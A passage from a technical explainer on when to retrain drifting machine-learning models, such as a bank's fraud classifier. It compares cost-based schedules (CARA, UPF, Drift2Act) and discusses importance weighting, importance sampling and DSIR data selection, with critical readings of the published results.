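With c = $500 and g = $10, this is √100 = 10 days. The bank then pays $50 a day for retraining and loses $50 a day to staleness, for a total of $100 a day. A 30-day schedule would cost about $167 a day, with $17 for retraining and $150 for staleness. Daily retraining would cost $505 a day. These amounts are small for a bank, but the interval depends only on the ratio of c to g.

The estimates of c and g can be rough. If the bank's figure for c is twice the true one, its interval is 41% too long, but its total cost is only 6% above the minimum. If the figure is four times the true one, the interval is twice as long as it should be and the cost is 25% above the minimum. To estimate g, the bank can train models on data up to several past dates and compare them on the same later payments, as Xiong and colleagues did with hospital records.

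The rule assumes that decay is steady, that every retraining costs the same, and that a new model is fully up to date. Decay is often uneven. The hospital admission model that Williams and colleagues never retrained fell behind mainly in the later years. A schedule based on its average decay would have retrained too often at first and too rarely later.

Even a new fraud model is out of date, because its labels come from disputes, which take time to arrive. If the latest complete labels are 90 days old, the model starts out 90 days stale, which adds 90 × $10 = $900 to the daily cost. This amount is the same for every retraining interval, so the best interval is still 10 days. But getting labels 10 days sooner would save $100 a day, as much as the 10-day schedule costs without the label delay.

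The same model gives a trigger that does not require g. Over the best interval, the accumulated staleness loss is gT²/2 = 10 × 100/2 = $500, which equals the price of retraining. The bank can therefore add up its staleness losses and retrain when they reach that price, which shortens the interval if decay speeds up. Waiting until a single day's loss reaches $500 would take 50 days and cost $260 a day on average. That is too long to wait, because retraining also prevents losses on all the following days. However, the staleness loss is hard to measure because it is a comparison with a fresh model, which the bank does not have until it retrains.

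### Schedules and drift alarms

A fixed schedule is easy to staff and needs no monitoring, but it retrains even when there is little drift and may leave a suddenly outdated model in place for weeks. Nigenda and colleagues simulated a drifting model and compared retraining at regular intervals with retraining triggered by the model's error. For the same number of retrainings, the error-triggered system had a clearly lower average error. The simulation was artificial, and they note that the benefit varies between applications. An error-based trigger also needs recent labels.

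Many operators prefer to retrain whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested this policy on New South Wales electricity prices in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023). ADWIN, a detector that looks for a difference between older and newer results, triggered 20 retrainings. The lowest-cost schedule in hindsight averaged 2.4 across a range of retraining costs. The additional retrainings raised the share of queries answered correctly from 71% to 72%, a gain of about one percentage point.

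An operator can make a drift detector less sensitive, but a significance level of 1% or 5% has no known relation to the cost of retraining. The same alarm can justify retraining a small model that retrains in minutes but not a large one that needs weeks of validation.

One way to avoid needless retraining is to check whether drift has reduced accuracy. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation* (Rastikerdar and Guan, 2024) describes WildFiT, a system for battery-powered cameras that identify animals in remote places. When WildFiT detects a change in the background scenery or in the mix of predicted species, the camera pastes stored pictures of animals onto its recent backgrounds. The species in each picture is already known, so these images form a labelled test set for the new conditions. The camera fine-tunes the model only if accuracy on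 this set has fallen.

WildFiT was up to 1.5% more accurate than periodic fine-tuning with the same number of updates, averaged over 27 locations in the Serengeti. It could also reach the same accuracy with as few as half the updates. Checking whether an alarm called for fine-tuning was up to 160 times faster than a round of fine-tuning. At that speed, if costs are proportional to time and the check is always right, checking every alarm lowers the total cost as long as more than one alarm in 160 is needless.

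The check relies on zebras looking the same in March as in January. A bank could similarly mix past fraudulent payments into current ones to test for some kinds of covariate or label shift, but the result would be misleading if fraudsters had changed their methods.

### CARA: losses near the current queries

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give the example of a firm that predicts house prices for customers interested only in mansions. If studio apartment prices change, the model becomes less accurate across the whole market but not for the firm's customers. Their Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA) therefore gives more weight to the model's mistakes on examples that resemble current queries, the unlabelled inputs the model has to answer.

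For a query q and a batch of n labelled examples, CARA calculates

ψ(q) = (1/n) · Σ sim(q, x) · ℓ(x)

where ℓ(x) is the model's loss on example x. The similarity sim(q, x) is 1 if q and x are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. CARA adds up ψ over all current queries, using the newest labelled batch. It then subtracts the same sum calculated on the model's own training batch. The difference is the estimated staleness cost. Without the subtraction, the estimate would also rise when customers merely started asking harder questions, which retraining on unchanged data would not help with.

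The estimate has several weaknesses. Overfitting can make the difference positive even without drift. Regol and colleagues point out that CARA assumes the task stays equally difficult. If new fraud is harder for every model, CARA counts the extra mistakes as staleness. And because the similarities do not have to add up to one, a query unlike any labelled example contributes almost nothing. The old model would therefore appear safe to use on a completely new type of payment.

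CARA collects the estimates for past batches in a cost matrix. Each row represents a model, and each column represents a batch the operator might use it on. In this invented example, retraining costs 20 and the initial model comes from batch 0.

| Model trained on | Cost at batch 1 | Cost at batch 2 | Cost at batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 0 | 5 | 12 | 25 |
| Batch 1 | 20 | 5 | 12 |
| Batch 2 | – | 20 | 5 |
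| Batch 3 | – | – | 20 |

Keeping the initial model throughout costs 5 + 12 + 25 = 42. Retraining at batch 2 costs 5 + 20 + 5 = 30, the lowest total of any schedule. With a complete matrix, a short calculation finds the best schedule in hindsight, but the operator has to decide before the later columns exist. CARA therefore searches the past matrix for a simple rule that would have been cheap, and applies that rule from then on. It comes in three variants:

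- The threshold variant retrains when the current staleness cost reaches a set level.
- The cumulative variant retrains when the staleness costs since the last retraining add up to a set level.
- The periodic variant retrains after a set number of batches.

In the example, a threshold of 10, a cumulative threshold of 15 and a period of two batches all lead to retraining at batch 2. Setting the threshold to 20, the cost of retraining, would delay retraining to batch 3 and raise the total cost to 37.

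Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tuned each variant on 25 batches and tested it on later ones. The table shows how much more each variant cost, on average, than the best schedule in hindsight, over a range of retraining costs. DDM is the older detector that Gama and colleagues proposed.

| Data | CARA, threshold | CARA, cumulative | CARA, periodic | Never retrain | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
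| Electricity prices | 8% | 40% | 64% | 17% | 286% | 157% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 5% | 141% | 86% | 100% |
| Forest types | 26% | 28% | 38% | 189% | 74% | 57% |

On the flight-delay data, ADWIN cost 86% more than the best schedule, although it retrained about as often (24 times, against an average of 25). The best schedule retrained more often when the cost of retraining was lower, whereas ADWIN retrained equally often at every cost. On the electricity-price data, two of the three CARA variants cost more than never retraining, even though they had been tuned on 25 past batches.

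The comparison is biased towards CARA because Mahadevan and Mathioudakis calculated the costs with CARA's own staleness estimate instead of counting wrong answers. On electricity queries, CARA's threshold variant had an accuracy of 68%, compared with 64% for never retraining and 72% for ADWIN. The results support considering the cost of retraining when deciding whether to retrain, but they do not show that the percentages in the table would hold for real losses.

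### UPF: forecasting models that do not exist yet

CARA sets its rule in advance and cannot adjust it as results come in. Regol and colleagues propose the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), which forecasts the error rates of current and future models and updates the forecasts at every step.

Suppose the bank scores N payments a week, each mistake costs e, and retraining costs c. Write error(i, t) for the error rate in week t of a model trained in week i. UPF tries to minimise

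α · (number of retrainings) + Σ error(i, t), with α = c/(eN)

where the sum runs over the weeks ahead and i is the latest training week at each point. The ratio α is the price of retraining as a share of what the bank would lose if it got every payment in a week wrong. With 1,000 payments a week, $10 per mistake and a $500 retraining, α is 500/10,000 = 0.05. Retraining then pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by one percentage point for five weeks.

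UPF uses the error rates of models that the operator has already trained. Most of the tests had seven past periods, which gave 21 pairs of a model and a later period to test it on. UPF fits a linear regression that predicts the error rate from the training date, the test date, the time between them and a measure of how far the average inputs have recently moved. The operator can then enter next month as the training date and get a forecast for a model that hasn't been trained yet. Each forecast is a probability distribution, which is wider when the regression's past errors were larger.

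At each step, UPF calculates the distribution of total future cost for retraining now and for keeping the current model, allowing for later retrainings in both cases. It picks the option with the lower 95th percentile, which is the cost that option has only a 5% chance of exceeding. For example, if keeping the model has a median cost of 2.5 and a 95th percentile of 3.1, while retraining has a median of 2.6 and a 95th percentile of 2.9, UPF would retrain, whereas a rule based on medians would keep the model.

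This caution reduced costs on five of six data sets, by about 4% on flight delays and one artificial data set and by less than 1% on the other three. The median rule was slightly better on the sixth, electricity prices. UPF treats its forecast errors as independent, so if the regression is too optimistic about every future model at once, the true 95th percentile is higher than the calculated one.

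### A limit on useful retrainings

Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Let L be the most that one additional step of newer training data can change the error rate in any period. Over T steps, they say, the best schedule has at most

T − √(α/L)

retrainings. The reasoning starts from a schedule that already has r retrainings. One more can make the model at most T − r steps newer, for at most T − r steps, so it lowers the summed error by at most L(T − r)². If that is less than α, further retraining cannot pay.

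The bank's α is 0.05 over 12 weeks. If training data one week newer lowers the error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, then L = 0.002 and the limit is 12 − √25 = 7 retrainings. If the error rate rises by the full 0.2 points for every week of age, the bank can also calculate the best schedule directly. Compared with a fresh model every week, never retraining loses $1,560 over the 12 weeks. Retraining once, in week 6 or 7, reduces the total to $1,220, and retraining twice brings it to $1,440, including $500 for each retraining. The best number is therefore one, well below the limit of seven. The square-root rule is much more useful here, as it gives an interval of √(2 × 500/20), or about seven weeks.

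The formula's limit can also be one retraining too low. The argument rules out further retrainings only after the first r for which L(T − r)² is below α, so the safe limit is T + 1 − √(α/L). For example, if each step of newer data always lowers the error by L, and α is a quarter of L, retraining at all T steps is best, but the published formula allows at most T − 1 retrainings.

In practice L is also unknown. On artificial data with covariate shift, Regol and colleagues set L to the largest change they had observed. The formula then ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, whereas the best schedule in hindsight included no retraining once α reached about 0.5. A bank can use the limit to reject an expensive retraining programme, but not to decide when to retrain.

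### How UPF performed

The tests covered eight future steps and ten values of α, from zero up to a value at which retraining would not be worthwhile even with perfect foresight. On electricity prices, UPF's average total cost was 2.58, compared with 2.72 for CARA's threshold variant, 2.81 for ADWIN and 2.42 for perfect foresight. UPF was also ahead on five of the other six data sets, though on three of them its lead over CARA was less than half a percent. On flight delays, CARA was ahead by half a percent. UPF's largest lead was on wildlife photographs, where its cost was 3.05 and the best alternative's was 3.74, but that comparison had only three trials.

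The table shows two of the retraining prices for electricity.

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Accuracy at α = 0.1 | Total cost at α = 0.1 | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

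When the retraining cost was low, UPF retrained less than half as often as it should have. The much simpler policy of retraining at all eight steps might have had a lower total cost. Its retraining cost would have been 0.24 higher than with perfect foresight. If accuracy had stayed at 83%, its total cost would have been about 2.17, below UPF's 2.24. Regol and colleagues did not report results for this policy.

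At the high price, CARA and perfect foresight both kept the original model throughout, so their costs should have been identical, but the reported costs differ by 0.10, perhaps because the methods ran on different trials. This casts some doubt on the overall gap of 0.14 between UPF and CARA, although the gap of 0.49 at the low price is too large to explain this way.

CARA was also at a disadvantage because it had seven past batches for tuning instead of 25, and because Regol and colleagues applied it to the old model's estimated loss without subtracting that model's loss on its training data. With only two past batches, CARA's cost was 2.65 times UPF's on the artificial covariate shift but about 3% lower than UPF's on electricity prices.

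UPF did worst on reviews of video games, where error rates followed a less regular pattern. When the retraining cost was low, it retrained about the right number of times but at the wrong moments, and methods that retrained more often did better. Regol and colleagues also tested UPF with incorrect values of α on this data. The total cost rose by more than 1% only when α was far from its true value, and overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it. An operator who is unsure of the retraining cost is therefore safer leaning towards the lower estimate.

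Both methods use labels from every period up to the latest one. With card fraud, labels for the most recent one to three months would be missing, so UPF would have to forecast the current error rate as well as future ones. The tests did not include such a delay.

### Choosing among several responses

Retraining is also not the only possible response. The bank could return to an earlier version of the classifier, correct its probabilities, buy more labels or send doubtful payments to investigators. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe Drift2Act, a controller that chooses among seven actions with different costs:

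| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Recalibrate the model's probabilities | 0.2 |
| Hand some cases to people | 0.3 |
| Adapt the model to recent unlabelled inputs | 1.0 |
| Return to an earlier version | 1.5 |
| Retrain | 12.0 |
| Buy labels | 0.05 each |

The controller first estimates the probability of no drift, covariate shift, concept drift and a change in one subgroup, using MMD, a classifier that tells old data from new, and changes in the model's confidence and calibration. It then looks up the expected benefit of each action under each kind of drift in a table, which Lamaakal and colleagues filled in by simulating drift and trying the actions. Under covariate shift, retraining lowered the error rate by 8.5 percentage points, and adaptation lowered it by 7 with one twelfth of the resources. Under concept drift, retraining lowered it by 10.5 points and adaptation by only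 3.

The controller also labels a random sample of recent inputs and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound is below a limit (20% in the tests), the controller may take only actions that use few resources. Above the limit, it hands cases to people and schedules a rollback to an earlier version. If the last rollback was too recent, it schedules retraining instead. It must wait 800 steps between retrainings and can obtain at most 3,000 labels in total.

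Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue slides that came from one hospital after another, with labels arriving 50 steps late.

| Method | Operating cost | Steps above the error limit | Steps to recover from drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms without any response | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retraining every 1,200 steps | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Controller without the upper bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
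| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The full controller cost about 40% less than scheduled retraining and recovered sooner. On images in different styles, such as sketches and paintings, it cost 29.8 and exceeded the limit in one step, while scheduled retraining cost 45.0 and exceeded it in 14. Knowing the kind of drift helped the controller recover faster. On the tissue slides, recovery took 62 steps with the four probabilities and 90 when Lamaakal and colleagues replaced them with a single drift score. Late labels slowed recovery, which took 78 steps with a delay of 100 steps and 54 when labels arrived immediately.

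The count of steps above the limit includes only the cases the model decided itself, so the controller can lower it by handing difficult cases to humans. Forty steps of human help are also assumed to cost only as much as one retraining. This may be far from true for a bank whose investigators are already busy.

A more serious problem is that the published settings do not fit the results. The labelling rule samples at most 64 inputs, and the formula for the upper bound adds at least 31 percentage points at that sample size. The bound would therefore stay above the 20% limit even if the model made no mistakes, and the controller would hand cases to people at every step. Lamaakal and colleagues may have pooled labels from several samples or used a tighter formula. A bank that wanted to copy the design would have to settle this first, and also replace the seven invented costs with its own.

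## Importance weighting and importance sampling in retraining

When a bank retrains its fraud classifier, most of its labelled payments are old. It can respond to drift with importance weighting, which makes some payments count for more so that the training data as a whole resembles current production data. Importance sampling uses the same mathematics to reduce the number of training steps. It shows the model some payments more often and scales down their effect to compensate. This leaves the training objective unchanged, so sampling does not respond to drift.

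### Fitting a model to weighted data

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over n examples. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed multiplying each example's loss by its importance weight:

weighted training loss = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · ℓ(x_i, y_i), with w(x) = P_prod(x) / P_ref(x)

These are the same weights used to adjust old error measurements to reflect production, and the bank can again estimate them with a classifier that distinguishes old payments from new ones.

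The weights matter most when the model is too simple for the data. Suppose the bank flags every payment above a single limit, although the best limit would be $500 on the website and $200 in the app. If 80% of payments come through the website, the best compromise is probably close to $500. If the app's share rises to half, the best single limit is lower, and weighting the old payments moves the model's limit there without any new labels. A model that can set a separate limit for each channel learns both limits with or without weights, given enough data. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that Shimodaira had already shown that unweighted training is the best choice for large samples if the model can represent the true relation.

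### What uneven weights cost

Suppose that only 10% of the reference payments came through the app, and that half of production payments now do. Of 1,000 reference payments, the 100 from the app each get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the 900 from the website get 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (100 × 25 + 900 × 0.309) = 360

A weighted average over these 1,000 payments is about as noisy as a plain average over 360 payments from production, if the loss varies about as much in both channels. The effective sample size would be 640 with the milder shift in the earlier example, from 20% to 50% app payments.

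The bank can soften the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights become 2.24 and 0.745, app payments carry 25% of the total weight instead of 50%, and the effective sample size rises to 800. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this exponent as a trade-off between correcting the shift and adding variance. Operators often choose it by importance-weighted cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and compares the exponents by their weighted loss on the rest. The paper argues that picking a single exponent ignores uncertainty about which is right, so it averages over models instead.

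Weights usually become more uneven as the number of features grows, because old and new payments are then easier to tell apart. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) trains a model to compress the inputs into a few features, then estimates the weights from those. If the compressed features keep everything that matters for the answer, the weights are easier to estimate and vary less. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants of the same algorithm across six data sets, which is little evidence of how it compares with other methods.

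*Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) trained several classifiers on unrepresentative survey samples to predict how people vote, and found that weighting helped only some of them. In one experiment, it raised the macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the possible answers) of CatBoost, a model built from decision trees, from 0.089 to 0.165. Even the classifiers that improved scored well below fine-tuned language models, which suggests that covariate shift was not the classifiers' main problem.

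### Concept drift and missing inputs

Weighting reuses old labels, so it cannot correct for concept drift, and using it in training can make the model worse. If small supermarket purchases have become both more common and more often fraudulent, weighting gives more influence to the old examples of such purchases, nearly all of which were honest. The retrained classifier may then be even more confident that these purchases are safe.

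Weighting also cannot make up for inputs missing from the old data, such as payments from a newly launched app. If all the old payments were made on the web and half of payments now come through the app, the web payments get a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5. Correct weights average 1 over the old data when it covers all of production, so an average of 0.5 means that half of production is missing from it. If software rescales the weights to average 1, the average no longer shows this gap.

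### Resampling text

Operators of language models often have far more text than they can afford to train on. They can use the weights to choose a subset instead of multiplying every document's loss. Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR), from Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, needs a large raw collection and a small sample of the kind of text the operator wants, called the target. Neither needs labels. DSIR has three steps:

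1. List each document's words and pairs of neighbouring words, and use a hash function to assign each item to one of 10,000 buckets. "Alice is eating" gives five items: three words and two pairs.
2. Count how often each bucket occurs in the target and in the raw collection. For each item in a document, divide its bucket's share of the target by its share of the raw collection. The product of these ratios is the document's weight.
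3. Draw documents without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. A fast way to do this is to add a particular kind of random noise to the logarithm of each weight and keep the documents with the highest totals.

For example, if a document contains three items that are 2, 3 and 0.5 times as common in the target as in the raw collection, its weight is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. The draw is random, so it includes some less typical documents as well as the highest-scoring ones. On one 96-core computer, DSIR selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, in 4.5 hours.

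For each of eight classification tasks, Xie and colleagues used DSIR to select 25 million texts, with the task's unlabelled inputs as the target. They continued training RoBERTa, an older language model, on those texts, then fine-tuned it on the task.

| Additional training text | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 82.2 |
| Random selection | 82.6 |
| Classifier with a randomised threshold | 82.9 |
| Collections chosen by experts | 83.5 |
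| Highest scores from the same classifier | 83.7 |
| DSIR | 83.8 |

More than half of DSIR's lead over random selection comes from one task on computer science papers, and its lead over taking the classifier's highest scores is too small to mean much. The more useful result is that it matched the experts' collections without needing experts. When Xie and colleagues used the text selected for the least suitable of the other tasks, F1 fell by 6% on average, which is more than a good selection method raised it.

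An operator could use DSIR to address covariate shift, with last month's customer messages as the target and an archive as the raw collection. However, the tests of DSIR covered differences between subjects, not between time periods.

Multiplying the ratios also makes the weight depend heavily on a document's length. If every item is 5% more common in the target, a document with 100 items gets a weight of about 130, and one with 200 items gets about 17,000. Xie and colleagues limited the problem by using texts of equal length. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) also tests a version that averages the logarithms of the ratios instead of adding them, which reduces the dependence on length.

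### Learning how quickly examples go out of date

Density-ratio weights ignore an example's age except where age shows in the inputs. An operator who suspects slow concept drift could make every example's weight shrink with age, but some patterns last longer than others. Jain and Shenoy (2022), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, let the rate depend on the example's content:

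w(x, age) = Σ_k g_k(x) · exp(−a_k · age)

The decay rates a_k are fixed in advance. The experiments use 16 rates, each twice the previous one. A small neural network, the scorer, calculates how much of each rate to use for input x.

Suppose the bank uses two rates, one that halves a payment's weight every month and one that halves it every 24 months. The scorer might put 90% of a large electronics purchase's weight on the slow rate and 90% of a gift-card purchase's weight on the fast one. After six months, the electronics purchase has a weight of 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.016 = 0.76, and the gift-card purchase has a weight of 0.10.

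To train the scorer, Jain and Shenoy set aside labelled data from just after the training period. They update the classifier on the weighted older data, measure its loss on the newer data, and adjust the scorer to reduce that loss. The weights therefore reflect how useful old examples are for predicting later ones. Training took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long per pass through the data.

Their largest test used 39 million photographs, and the model had to assign each one to one of 712 regions of the world. They trained the model on about four and a half years of photographs, adjusted the scorer on the next six months, and then tested on five further years without updates. The table shows accuracy in each of those five years.

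| Method | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 45.9% | 44.1% | 41.0% |
| Best competing method | 47.2% | 46.0% | 43.3% |
| Weights from age and content | 49.1% | 48.4% | 47.2% |

The unweighted model lost 4.9 points between the first year and the fifth, and the weighted model lost 1.9. Some of the gain may come from the six months of newer photographs, which the unweighted model does not seem to have used. The competing method did use them, but was still 3.9 points behind the weighted model in the fifth year. The weighting method was ahead on four of five smaller data sets. On the other, portraits from school yearbooks, it scored 82.8% and another method scored 83.7%.

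Jain and Shenoy (2024) show in a later summary, *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift*, that the scorer gave more weight to modern-looking cameras and computers in another set of photographs. They also note that the method loses some accuracy on data from the distant past, which is reasonable if past conditions will not return.

Unlike density-ratio weights, these weights can reduce the influence of labels that have become wrong. The classifier still cannot learn a kind of fraud that is absent from the training data. The method also requires recent labels, so a bank that waits three months for disputes would adjust its scorer to a period that ended three months ago.

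### Reducing the noise in training steps

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. An example's gradient gives the direction of parameter change that would increase its loss fastest, and how steeply the loss would rise. The ideal step moves the parameters opposite to the average gradient over all the training data. Calculating that average for every step would take too long, so the algorithm estimates it from a few random examples, and noise in the estimate slows training.

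Suppose there are N examples and the model has a single parameter, so that each gradient g_i is one number. If the algorithm draws example i with probability p_i, it divides the gradient by N · p_i, the same correction that the bank used when measuring accuracy from an uneven sample. The expected step is then the true average, written ḡ, and the variance is

(1/N²) · Σ g_i² / p_i − ḡ²

Only the sum depends on the probabilities, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at least (Σ |g_i|)². It reaches this minimum when p_i is proportional to |g_i|, so the best rule is to draw examples with probability proportional to the size of their gradients.

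For example, take four gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 9, whose average is 3.

| Gradient | Uniform probability | Gradient used | Proportional probability | Gradient used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each of three) | 1/4 | 1 | 1/12 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 9 | 9/12 | 9 × 1/3 = 3 |

With uniform sampling, the variance is (3 × 2² + 6²)/4 = 12. With proportional sampling, every draw gives exactly 3, so the variance is zero. The effective sample size would be misleading here because its formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged. With correction factors of 3 and 1/3, it counts each draw as only 43% of an ordinary one.

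Real gradients have many components and point in different directions, so some noise remains even with proportional sampling. If the fourth gradient were −9, proportional sampling would reduce the variance from 18.75 to 6.75, because each corrected gradient would be either 3 or −3. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) gives the general rule, which uses the gradient's length instead of its absolute value.

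Importance sampling alone doesn't correct for drift, because the average step is still the one for the old training data. A bank that wanted to correct for drift and reduce noise could draw payments with probability p_i proportional to w_i · |g_i| and multiply each gradient by w_i / (N · p_i). The average step would then approximate the one for production data.

### A cheap substitute for gradient size

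Calculating every example's gradient to decide which examples to use would defeat the purpose of sampling, which is to save computation. In an early experiment, *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2017) found that sampling by exact gradient size took over 100 times as long as sampling by loss. But loss is only a rough guide to gradient size.

*Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2018) uses an upper bound on the size of each example's gradient that depends only on the network's last layer. For a fraud classifier with one output and cross-entropy loss, the bound is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. If the classifier gives a payment a 2% chance of being fraudulent, the difference is 0.02 if the payment was honest and 0.98 if it was fraudulent. The training algorithm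 would draw the missed fraud 49 times as often as an honest payment with the same prediction, then scale down its gradient by the same factor.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a large batch at random, for example 48 images, and run the network on it to calculate the scores.
2. Draw a smaller batch of 16 from these, with probabilities proportional to the scores.
3. Calculate the full gradients for the 16, rescale them and update the network.

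Running a network forwards takes about half as long as calculating the gradients afterwards. Scoring 48 images therefore takes about as long as training on 16, so the method doubles the time per step and is only worthwhile if it at least halves the variance. The algorithm estimates the reduction in variance during training and samples uniformly until it is large enough. Early in training, the gradients are all of similar size, so importance sampling has little benefit.

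The largest gain came when Katharopoulos and Fleuret fine-tuned an image classifier to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. After half an hour of training, test error was 28.1% with importance sampling and 33.7% with uniform sampling. For networks trained from scratch on small photographs, importance sampling reduced error from 8.7% to 7.9% on an easier set and from 34% to 32% on a harder one. Every method had the same training time, so these results show faster training rather than a better final model. Sampling by loss increased the noise early in training, and it slowed learning in a test on handwritten digits.

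### Why weights fade in large networks

Weighting for drift can have almost no effect on a large network that trains for long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share had no clear relation to the weights.

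The usual loss for classifiers explains this. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the model's score favours the correct answer. For large margins, the loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 5 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 5, or about 1.6. That reduction matters when margins are around 2 but hardly at all when they are around 50. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep reducing its loss by enlarging all the margins, so the weights gradually lose their influence. In the limit, a linear classifier converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on each side. Wang and colleagues explain that weights cannot move this boundary because a weight of 5 is equivalent to including five copies of an example, and copies do not change where the nearest examples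 are.

Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of the weights fade when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. But with the more extreme weights, the results took over 100 passes through the data to settle, and people typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four. The weights would therefore still have an effect in a short retraining run.

Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored part of the weighting's effect by keeping the margins from growing. The size of that effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, which Byrd and Lipton see no principled way to set. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help.

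Unlike weighting, removing examples changed the result. The bank could therefore drop most of its old web payments instead of giving them small weights. In the earlier example, keeping only 100 web payments to match the 100 app payments would leave 200 examples, compared with an effective sample size of 360 for weighting.

### Keeping the effect of the weights

Later work explains the fading and suggests ways around it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, weights change how fast a linear classifier approaches its final boundary but not the boundary itself. The approach is very slow, since halving the remaining distance in their bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. If no linear boundary separates the classes, the weights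 do affect the final result. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves a similar result for a class of neural networks, though weights may determine which of several equally good solutions the network reaches.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied how re-weighting affects the early phase of training. They trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without re-weighting, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With re-weighting, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, training with and without re-weighting eventually reaches the same result.

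A bank can therefore keep the benefit by stopping training early. It would track the model's error on held-out payments, weighted to match production, and keep the version with the lowest error.

Wang and colleagues changed the loss function instead. If the loss falls like 1/m for large margins m, a weight of 5 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 5, so the weight's influence does not shrink as margins grow. They trained networks on images of 4,000 cats and 400 dogs until the networks made no training errors, and also ran tests on portraits in which hair colour was correlated with gender. With weights, the new loss gave accuracy up to 9 percentage points higher than the usual one. Exaggerating the weights by raising them to a power of 1.5 or 2 improved accuracy further. However, after careful tuning, another modified loss was about 2 points ahead on the cats and dogs. Stopping training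 early improved results with both the new loss and the usual one.

The effect of importance weights fades only in a model flexible enough to classify all its training data correctly. A small fraud model usually can't do this, because fraudulent and honest payments often look alike. An operator can also retrain only a network's last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weights for this kind of retraining when there are more examples than adjustable parameters.

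### Fine-tuning comparisons since 2025

Random selection has looked like a strong competitor in recent tests. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) used DSIR on DataComp, a benchmark for choosing image-caption pairs to train on. Keeping half the data gave a score of 0.123 with DSIR and 0.125 with random selection, a difference within the margin of error. When DSIR kept only 30%, the score fell to 0.108.

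DSIR compares only words, so it can miss what a particular model still has to learn. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) compared DSIR with LESS, which selects examples whose gradients resemble those of a few target examples. Across three language models, LESS did better on 25 of 27 scores. However, in the tests in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, selecting data with LESS took ten times as much computing as the training that followed.

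Favouring difficult examples has not worked reliably either. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) fine-tuned language models on data chosen by five measures of difficulty. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. Most methods, including random selection, nearly matched training on the full dataset while using half the data. The difficulty-based methods do not reweight the selected examples to correct the imbalance, so they also change what the model learns.

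Selection can also make results less repeatable. In *Sensitivity of Stability*, Singh and Sorrell (2025) fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They counted how often two models, trained on separate samples from the same source, differed in performance by more than a set threshold. They did so in 2.2% of cases with uniform sampling and in over 80% with gradient-based selection, though gradient-based selection produced more accurate models. Its rule makes an example's selection probability grow exponentially with gradient size and does not correct for the uneven sampling, so the result does not apply directly to Katharopoulos and Fleuret's unbiased method.

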